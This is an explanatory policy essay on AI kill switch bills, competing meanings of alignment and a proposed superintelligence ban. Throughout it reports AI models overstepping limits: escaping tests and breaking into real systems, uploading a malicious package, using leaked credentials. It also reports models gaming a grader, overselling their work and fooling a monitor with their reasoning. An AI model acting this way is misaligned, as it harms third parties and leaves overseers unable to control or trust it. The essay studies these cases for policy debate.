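The Reuters article *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains the last of these as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's text is broader, because it requires only that the system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, but sets no minimum level of risk. A chatbot that learned to flatter customers to keep them talking would arguably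 qualify, if nobody intended it to do so. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so flattery should not lead to a shutdown, but the company would still have to report an incident.

The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This encourages companies to test their models hard without fear of a government order. But if a test showed a model sabotaging its own off switch, the Secretary could not act on that result until something similar happened outside a test.

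It is unclear whether the bill would cover the incident its sponsors cite. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the model left it. The government's argument seems better, but adding one sentence to the bill would make it unnecessary.

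An order under the Kill Switch Act could require anything from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could study them. That makes sense, but it means the company could not destroy the model. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

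A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it would lose far more by disobeying than by closing the service. A company earning $100 million a day could afford the fine.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The figure is believable, but it is weak evidence of support for this bill's details, since voters might have pictured a company's button, a government order or a plug in a wall. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless they pass before then.

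### State laws and newer proposals

States have mostly avoided imposing shutdown requirements since the veto of SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to maintain a kill switch. Montana's Right to Compute Act, as first introduced in 2025, would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control. The version that passed requires them to have a risk management policy instead.

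California may now reverse direction. In November 2026 its governor's office recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The same week, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, so an official would have to decide under pressure what counts as evidence.

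### What a shutdown would cost those who depend on the system

The House bill would not require Paul's doctors to build a kill switch, because a small company's prescription checker falls far below the bill's thresholds. But if the checker sends queries to a large company's model, it stops working when that model does.

A group of hospitals might handle 1,000 scans a day, of which its radiologists can read 600 without AI. Shutting down the AI would delay 400 scans a day, leaving a backlog of 2,800 after a week. If the hospitals kept an older program that can handle 300 a day, the backlog after a week would be 700. Power grids have less room for delay, because supply must match demand from second to second. A grid operator that had handed control to an AI would need staff or simpler software ready to take over at once.

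Much of this harm comes from dependence on the AI, not from the shutdown law. An ordinary outage or a bankrupt supplier would leave the hospitals with the same backlog, so they need a backup anyway. But a government order is worse in some ways, because it could affect every customer at once and last for an unknown time. The previous version of the model is an obvious backup, but it may have the same fault. Hackers who gained control of the switch could also disable hundreds of hospitals simultaneously.

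Having a switch costs much less than using it, so the harder decision is when to use it. If a one-day shutdown would do $50 million of harm and prevent an incident costing $5 billion, it would be worth ordering whenever the chance of that incident was above 1%. An official would have to estimate that chance within hours, largely from the company's own data, and might wait too long because a shutdown would certainly delay hospital scans, while the incident might never happen. A switch is more useful if hospitals and power grids can manage without the system for a while, because the people in charge will be more willing to use it.

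The House bill partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. But the duties fall on the AI company, which cannot tell whether a hospital's backup works. The company has to notify users only after it receives the order, and then only "to the extent practicable". The Bureau of AI recommends that organizations record how to disable each important system and what would fail as a result, then run a live drill where feasible. The hospital could, for example, turn off the drug-ordering agent for one quiet afternoon a year and have the pharmacists place the orders themselves.

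## Alignment: aligned with whom, and to what

Researchers use "alignment" to mean, roughly, that an AI system does what people want, in which case people need an off switch less often. They disagree about whose wishes count and whether it is enough for the system to try to follow them. Politicians have added other meanings.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what H wants. If H asks for a flight to Portland, meaning the one in Oregon, and the assistant books a flight to Portland, Maine, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned.

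Christiano calls this "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). His stereotype of a misaligned system is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

The definition deliberately leaves out whether the AI succeeds and whether H wants anything good. Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for the task of making powerful AI produce good outcomes, which would make the ticket to Maine a small failure of alignment. A statute that used the narrow sense would require a prosecutor to prove what a machine was trying to do. In the broad sense, almost any harmful error could count as misalignment, so the word would add little to a law that already prohibited the harm.

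### From instructions to values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asked what an AI should be aligned to. His answers range from literal instructions to moral values. Suppose a man tells his shopping assistant, "Order my usual groceries, but cheaper."

| What the AI follows | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Swaps every item for the cheapest version, including the cat's prescription food | Too literal |
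| Expressed intentions | Keeps the cat food and saves money elsewhere | The man may intend something unwise, or not have thought about the case |
| Revealed preferences | Adds the potato chips he always buys on Fridays | People often choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Leaves out grapefruit juice, which he doesn't know interferes with his medicine | Somebody must guess what he would want if he knew more |
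| Interests | Replaces the chips with vegetables | One person's interests can conflict with another's |
| Values | Refuses cheap shrimp produced with forced labor | People disagree about values |

Few researchers want an AI that only follows instructions literally. Gabriel argues that even following its operator's intentions is not enough, because an advanced AI will meet situations the operator never considered and must still act sensibly. Aligning AI with users' preferences also has problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that companies often infer what users want from their clicks and train models to provide it, although people may not benefit from what they click on. Satisfying users can also harm others, as when the pursuit of engagement spreads misinformation.

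According to *Position* (2024), which restates the ladder, Gabriel considers values the best goal at the current stage of AI development. But he leaves them hard to measure. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes his definition as vague and proposes treating values as the criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Researchers could then study values more easily by asking people about real choices they had made, but this wouldn't settle what to do when two people's criteria conflict.

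*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that most research has concentrated on aligning AI with a single operator. An AI used by millions of people needs principles that they can agree on, or some of them will impose their views on the rest. A drafter could require AI systems to follow instructions, which an inspector can check fairly easily, but this wouldn't protect anyone from bad instructions. Requiring alignment with values would protect people better, but nobody can say what that would involve.

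### Choosing a goal and getting a model to adopt it

A developer who knows exactly what a model should do can still fail to produce one that does it. The developer has to set a training goal that matches what people want, which researchers often call outer alignment. The model then has to learn that goal rather than another habit that happened to score well, which they call inner alignment.

In September 2026 Anthropic published examples that fit both problems. In one training task, Claude knew that its instructions forbade force-quitting a program, but reasoned that the grader would look only at the final file. The goal was badly chosen because the score ignored something the developer cared about. In other tasks, Claude behaved recklessly on websites that it correctly took to be fake. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may have taught its models to assume they are in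 one whenever they are unsure. Nobody wanted them to learn this assumption, which is false on the real internet.

Inside AI companies, "alignment" often has the more routine meaning of training a model to behave as its maker specifies. Anthropic, for example, altered some training tasks so that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. In this sense, people can call a model well aligned if it mostly follows its maker's specification, whatever that contains.

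Experts who use different standards can reach opposite verdicts on whether a model is aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most language models of the time "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. He would probably even trust what one of them, Claude 3 Opus, would want after ideal reflection more than what a median human would want. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is gloomier, partly because models oversell their own work. Its author often leaves AI agents to work alone for long periods on difficult tasks that are hard to check, and acknowledges that this makes such faults more common and more visible. Hubinger's comparison concerns a model's deepest values, while the complaint about overselling concerns whether it reports honestly on its work.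 A senator who asked both men whether today's AI is aligned would get a yes and a no, and might wrongly conclude that one of them had the facts wrong.

### How alignment differs from safety, security, reliability and control

A safe system is one that is unlikely to cause serious harm. A model that faithfully helps its user design a dangerous virus is aligned with that user but unsafe for everyone else. Matuschak, in *AI alignment*, objects to using "aligned" and "safe" interchangeably, because "Aligned AI still poses terrible risk." Companies therefore add filters that block dangerous requests even when the model would help with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in one such filter from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse was a failure of safety, but it is not evidence about what the models were trying to do.

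Security means that outsiders can't steal the system or tamper with it. If a developer stored the weights of a perfectly aligned model on an unprotected server, a thief could copy them and retrain the model for fraud.

Alignment is different from reliability. An assistant that tries hard to help its user is aligned with that user even if it gets one sum in ten wrong, which makes it unreliable. Spyware that sends a user's passwords to a criminal every night without fail is reliable, but it is not aligned with the user.

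A system can also be under human control without being aligned. For example, a person can control a model that would sabotage its work if it could, by running it on an isolated computer and checking every output. That control lasts as long as the checks work.

### A benefits-office chatbot

Suppose a state benefits office buys a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment payments, and tells it to discourage claims. A woman whose employer has cut her to ten hours a week asks whether she can claim. The state's rules entitle her to $120 a week if she reports her wages. She then asks whether she could leave her wages off the claim.

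| Aligned with | "Can I claim?" | "Can I leave out my wages?" |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Tells her that the form is long and that many part-time workers' claims fail, and suggests waiting | Says no, and dwells on the penalties for fraud |
| The user | Tells her that she can probably get $120 a week, and helps with the form | Helps her do it, if it follows her wishes |
| The law | Explains the rule, the amount and the deadline | Says no, and explains how to report them |
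| The public | Probably gives the same answer as the law | Says no |

Everything the operator's version tells her could be true. If it deterred one in twenty of 10,000 eligible people, the office would save $60,000 a week. Under Christiano's definition this chatbot is aligned, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. He never claimed that alignment in his sense was enough for good behavior, but a statute that copied his definition would require chatbots like this one to obey the office.

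The answer in the user's row depends on which of Gabriel's meanings of alignment applies. A chatbot that follows the woman's wishes helps her hide her wages, while one that follows her interests refuses, because a fraud conviction would harm her far more than hiding the wages would help.

The last two rows are similar because a law passed by an elected legislature is usually the best available evidence of what the public wants. They differ when the law is out of date or the public is divided. If the rules cut off anyone who misses a deadline, most voters might want an exception for someone who was in the hospital, but a chatbot that made one would be overruling the legislature. Few people would want a chatbot to overrule the legislature whenever it thought voters would approve.

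AI companies already have to rank these parties. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for instance, put OpenAI's rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above the user's. It also limited what a business could make a model do to the business's users. A legislature would also have to choose an order, though it might prefer a different one.

### Politeness, bias and national values

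A polite chatbot can still be misaligned. The benefits chatbot could be courteous throughout while it talked the woman out of $120 a week. Outside the field, people often call a chatbot aligned if it is polite and misaligned if it insults somebody, and most developers do train for good manners.

Others use "alignment" to mean the absence of bias, which is one value among many. A hiring program might treat men and women identically and still reject everyone who had belonged to a union, because the employer wanted it to.

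Governments care more about political values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favor. The order governs federal purchases, so it doesn't apply to companies that sell nothing to the government.

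China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of these values includes democracy, freedom and equality, so a foreign developer could not tell from the words alone which answers to avoid. Other parts of the measures are clearer, such as the ban on content that incites people to subvert state power.

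The Chinese and American governments could easily disagree about the same answer. Chinese regulators would approve of a model that called Taiwan a province of China, while an American agency might call that answer propaganda. Each government would be asking for alignment in the laboratory sense, but would write part of the specification itself. Neither rule would do much about a model that expressed the approved opinions but broke into other people's computers.

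### What experts can judge today

Anthropic's September assessment is useful evidence about how well anyone can detect misalignment, because the company had full access to its own models and still changed its mind. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

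In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents the company then knew of as closer to operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back. By September, the company had concluded that the behavior was misaligned. It now thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored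 carrying on, and had recklessly pursued its task.

The change came mostly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. This suggests that its stated belief that it was in a simulation was not the main reason it attacked.

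Whether the model was misaligned still depends on the definition. If alignment means following literal instructions, there is a reasonable case that Mythos 5 was aligned, because it never stopped working on the exercise it had been given and no prompt listed which systems were off limits. But it was misaligned if alignment means following intentions, since nobody at Anthropic wanted it to target a real company's database.

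Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. When one of its automated monitors was later given the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what this result predicts.

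In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

Judging a whole model is harder than judging an incident. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that it was "very unlikely" that severe misalignment ran through a model's behavior unnoticed. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable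 enough to cause a catastrophe, which does not show that they are aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither.

Alignment is hard to test partly because a model, unlike an elevator under inspection, may behave better when it notices that somebody is testing it. METR (2026) made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March, and Anthropic lists it among the August report's limitations.

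Researchers can say more about particular acts. METR (2026) plotted known incidents in June by how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. Researchers can use a chart like that to rank past misconduct, but not to certify that a model will behave well next year.

### Whether a statute could require alignment

Suppose Congress enacted one sentence: "A developer shall ensure that its models are aligned." Critics would call this duty unenforceable. It does not specify whose goals the models must be aligned with, so the benefits office and the woman could both claim its protection. Even if Congress specified the developer's goals, a company would have no accepted way to prove compliance. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.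 Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

The law often demands things nobody can measure exactly, such as reasonable care, and a defender of the duty could cite this. But a court judging a surgeon's care can ask other surgeons what they would have done, and Cotra argues that AI developers do not yet have shared standards of this kind. Until they do, a general duty to align would probably punish a company whose model had already caused visible harm and do little about the others.

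Drafters therefore tend to replace "alignment" with terms for events, such as "loss of control", deceiving a developer or interfering with shutdown. A witness can testify that a model disabled a monitor on a certain date, but not that its values were wrong. The House kill switch bill comes closer to alignment itself, because one of its triggers is a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

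These substitutes leave a lot out. Nobody loses control of the benefits chatbot, which does exactly what its operator intends. A law against deception that required concealment would also miss the Mythos 5 incident, since Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. A model with bad goals that hasn't yet had a chance to act on them would pass every test based on events, yet this case worries many alignment researchers most.

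### Duties to test and disclose

Supporters of a more modest approach would require developers to test their models for misaligned behavior and publish what they find. Cotra argues for publishing the evidence itself, because companies' present claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Competitors could then copy methods that work. Outside scientists, who gain less from moving fast, could help set standards and tell whether an evaluator had been too friendly to the company. Cotra has an interest in the answer because she works at METR, which does such evaluations, but publishing the evidence would also expose METR to criticism.

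Under Trump's neutrality order, a vendor can already meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing things like its model's standing instructions, specifications and test results. An agency can then look for political judgments in that material without having to define neutrality perfectly.

But a company can satisfy a duty to test by choosing easy tests, and Anthropic's own checks missed the problem in Mythos 5 without any suggestion of bad faith. Disclosure can also be incomplete. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples left out of the public version of the risk report. When METR later studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic heavily redacted the study, but METR had the right to tell readers so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A statute could at least guarantee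 evaluators that right. It would also have to specify what happens after a bad result. Otherwise, a developer could publish an alarming result, release the model anyway and still comply.

These duties are better at revealing whom a system serves than what it has learned. If the benefits office had to publish its chatbot's instructions, a journalist could find the line about discouraging claims without any theory of alignment. But if the office had instead trained the chatbot on years of letters from unhelpful clerks, the published instructions might be only "answer questions about benefits". Somebody would have to compare the chatbot's answers with the rules, claim by claim, to discover that it was turning people away.

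## Banning superintelligence by name: the case for it and the objections

Testing and disclosure duties let a developer build a dangerous system and report on it afterwards. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar think some systems should never exist, and their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would make building them a crime. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It will lapse in January unless it passes before then, but its wording still matters because Casar wants to reintroduce part of it next year.

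### The argument for acting first

In an interview with the Associated Press, Sanders asked whether people really want a machine that "could act independently of human control" once it is smarter than they are. He argues that slowing down is not enough, and compares the country to a driver heading for a cliff, who has to "hit the brakes".

Legislators can usually wait to ban a product until it has harmed someone. If a drug turns out to be deadly, Congress can ban it and inspectors can remove it from stores. A superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from shutting it down, so a ban passed after it existed could be useless. But a legislature that acts earlier has no example to examine, so it has to define superintelligence broadly enough to be sure of covering it. A definition that broad will also cover some harmless systems, and supporters of a ban accept this in order to act in time.

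They also doubt there will be a clear warning. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its AI agents had reached the internet and were coordinating to break the company's restrictions. Congress would need much longer to pass a law. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

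According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagrees with people who want a better definition first. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories that only experts can apply, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. His first point is true of many laws, but few of them carry 20-year prison sentences.

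Some of the bill's supporters build AI themselves. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out "extremely right or extremely wrong" and objects to gambling on the result. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. We can't infer what most of their colleagues think from a few employees who chose to sign, but their support shows that someone can understand the technology well and still want the law to forbid it.

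The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. All three companies had therefore accepted that nobody should build some systems, at least for a time. But their promises applied only while safeguards were missing, whereas the bill would ban even a superintelligence with excellent safeguards.

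The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is conditional too, since it would lift its prohibition once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and said it was not a ban in the usual sense. A person could consistently sign the Statement and oppose the Sanders bill, because the bill sets no end to its prohibition.

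### What the bill would forbid

The bill classes a system as artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first is that it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second is that it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

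The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and according to Reason, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them.

Each of those four verbs covers different people. "Develop" covers the laboratory and probably its engineers. "Fund" could cover a venture capital firm, and "possess" could cover a student who has downloaded an open-weight model onto a university computer. "Deploy" includes internal use, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research would still break the law. This closes a gap in the House kill switch bill.

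A person who violated the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The software developer Ganglani explains in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that this means dissolution by a court.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which *Reason* considers a serious fault. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. This standard matters here because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. If an engineer forecast a one-in-ten chance that the next model would have a banned trait, a prosecutor could argue that starting the training run was reckless, even if everyone on the team hoped the trait would not appear. A supporter would say that this engineer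 ought to stop. If the law required intent, a company could avoid conviction by never writing down what it expected.

A separate part of the bill would pause all work on "advanced" AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, the Senate bill on testing AI. The ten thousand chips that would need almost four months to reach the higher threshold would reach the lower one in less than 12 days. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The Senate might therefore be able to prolong the pause greatly by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

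Afterwards a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Two wordings, twenty days apart

The definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, described a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the September 23 bill defines it as a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks.

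The imaginary system that beats every human on 70 of 100 tasks, and the median person on 95, is a superintelligence under both wordings. Seventy tasks are both a broad range and a majority, so the system qualifies whether "human" means the best human or an ordinary one. It failed nearly every research definition, so even the later wording sets a much lower bar than researchers do.

The two wordings give different results for a weaker system. The system in the second row of the table beats every human on 20 tasks, beats the median person on 45 (including those 20), and does about as well as the median person on the other 55.

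| System | September 3: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | September 23: exceeds humans in most domains or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Beats every human on 70 tasks and the median person on 95 | Covered | Covered |
| Beats every human on 20 tasks and the median person on 45 | Covered if "human" means an ordinary person, arguable if it means the best | Not covered |

The second system is roughly an artificial general intelligence, so the September 3 wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. According to the Resistbot petition, OpenAI's president had just declared the start of the "AGI era". If he was right, the September 3 wording might have outlawed a product already on sale.

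It is less clear that the later wording avoids this. Ganglani writes that nothing on the market meets the definition, and points out that the best models still fail tasks a competent intern can do. But a model can fail some of those tasks and still outperform the median person on most cognitive tasks, as today's leading models plausibly do. Whether they are already illegal would then depend on what "human" means. Cappelletti reports that Sanders told the Associated Press about a superintelligence that "becomes smarter than human beings", which leaves the question open. Judges would give the statute's text much more weight than a sponsor's remark, so the drafters would do better to write "the best humans" into the bill.

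The phrase "domains or tasks" also leaves open which of the two to count. If the 100 tasks are grouped into ten domains of ten, and the stronger system beats the best humans at seven tasks in each domain, it exceeds them in 70% of tasks. Counted by domain, it exceeds them in all ten if winning most of a domain's tasks is enough, but in none if it must win every task. The word "or" would presumably let a prosecutor use whichever count supported the case.

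The September 3 summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human performance. Without such a clause, a company could train a superintelligence, switch off one feature and claim that the result was legal. But someone has to decide which modifications count as easy. Adding a search tool takes an afternoon, while a month of further training by a skilled team is easy only for a large company.

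### A system that could disempower humanity

The second half of the definition does not require general intelligence. Ganglani suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably qualify. That seems doubtful, because the system must be able to plan *and* execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and a model that only prints a genetic sequence does not execute a plan. It might qualify if a court counted execution by people following its plan, but then a sufficiently detailed textbook would come close to qualifying too.

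The September 3 summary added that disempowerment could include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Overthrowing one government would not disempower humanity, and "undermining" is even broader, covering anything from sabotaging elections to publishing embarrassing leaks in common usage. A program that wrote persuasive propaganda might undermine a government without being able to seize power anywhere.

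The 70-task system's scores don't show which five tasks it is bad at, so they don't establish whether it meets this half of the definition. Inspectors also can't settle the question by letting a system try to overthrow humanity. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes the aim as making superintelligence as radioactive as enriched uranium. But inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, and they have no similar instrument for measuring a system's capacity to overthrow humanity.

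### The six precursor traits

The list of precursor traits would probably matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence, because a prosecutor could use it years earlier.

| Trait | What the sponsors seem to fear | Something harmless that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | An intelligence explosion | A coding assistant |
| Getting around restrictions to hack computers | Attacks like the one on Hugging Face | A tool that looks for holes in its owner's network |
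| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Terrorism | A model that designs gene therapies |
| Deceiving humans | A model that hides its plans | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | A system that removes its own safeguards | A chatbot that saves new instructions for itself |
| Subverting shutdown commands | A system that nobody can stop | Perhaps nothing |

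Banning the last trait is the easiest to defend, since few people have a legitimate use for a system that resists being switched off. Banning deception is much harder to defend. Any capable language model can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks it to play a swindler, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover all of them. The drafters could have limited the ban to models that deceive their own developers or users about what they are doing, which is probably what they had in mind.

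If the six traits are the whole list, the phrase "could lead to" mostly explains why they are on it. If they are only examples, a prosecutor could add others, and almost any improvement to an AI might lead to superintelligence, including a longer memory or more skill at mathematics.

Congress has used a list of traits before. Its 1994 ban on assault weapons named some guns by model and covered others by their features. A rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two features from a list that included a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed these features and went on selling nearly the same rifles. Developers might respond to the Sanders bill by removing traits from their models too. Removing a bayonet mount doesn't change how well a rifle shoots, but removing some traits from a model, such as the ability to help someone design a virus, would be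 a success because it would make the model less dangerous.

The sponsors planned for this. According to their summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. The first trait on the list, the ability to do AI research, would be harder to remove because that research consists largely of ordinary programming, mathematics and careful reading. A model without those skills might have little commercial value.

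### Whether the ban already covers today's models

*Reason* finds that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, which never defines it. The bill instead addresses the concept through its first precursor trait, which covers any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

A jury could apply this wording more easily than the undefined term. It would only have to look at the effect on research, not decide whether a series of different models counts as one "self" or how much human help is compatible with recursion. But today's models may already have that effect. In a press release about the bill, its sponsors wrote that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". *Reason* concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today.

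A defendant could reply that "automate the process" means automating all of it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer* for the growing delegation of research to AI, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation with no human intervention. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organization, says that AI systems at Anthropic did 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026 under only high-level supervision. That share would be too small if "automate" means automating all or most of the process.

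The defendant would still have to address the words "greatly accelerate". METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI alone had raised the company's rate of progress by about 70%. A lawyer could argue that "greatly" requires more than that, or that METR measured a whole company's progress while the bill concerns one system's capacity.

Anthropic would have an extra problem with this argument. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold that Cotra quotes as "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A jury might not see how that differs from greatly accelerating research.

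So critics are probably right that the bill covers too much, at least for the leading companies. The sponsors may not see that as a flaw. They complain in their press release that today's models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and anyone who believes that would want a law to cover them. But a voter who has heard only the bill's title would expect it to ban something that doesn't exist yet. If the sponsors want to ban models that people now use at work, they should say so plainly and defend it.

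### The cost to useful research

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". The pause does exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But that threshold applies only to the pause, so the ban on precursor traits could still cover a small model.

Useful and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate in biology. The sponsors cite AI's use in creating new viruses as a sign of danger, but doctors use modified viruses to carry working genes into patients' cells. Much of what makes a model good at designing those viruses would also help it design harmful ones. If "uplift" covers any help at all, the ban would block the therapy as well as the weapon. Limiting the term to help that a person couldn't easily get from a library would spare more of the useful research, but an expert would have to judge every case.

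A larger loss from a ban would be the benefits that a safe superintelligence might have brought. Nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk of a machine that doesn't exist, so neither side can win this argument with a calculation. People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely will accept the loss, just as they would give up a promising drug that had a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody who took it.

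### A permanent ban in one country

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of the bill but opposes it because the ban would be both permanent and unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) said that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. The changes the sponsors made before September 23 narrowed the definition but left the ban permanent, so they would not have satisfied him.

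Permanence may matter less than it seems, because a later Congress can repeal any statute. But repeal is difficult, since the House, the Senate and usually the president all have to agree. If researchers solved the problem of control in 2035, a ban like the one the Statement's signers want would end once there was consensus and public support. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would first have to vote to legalize superintelligence.

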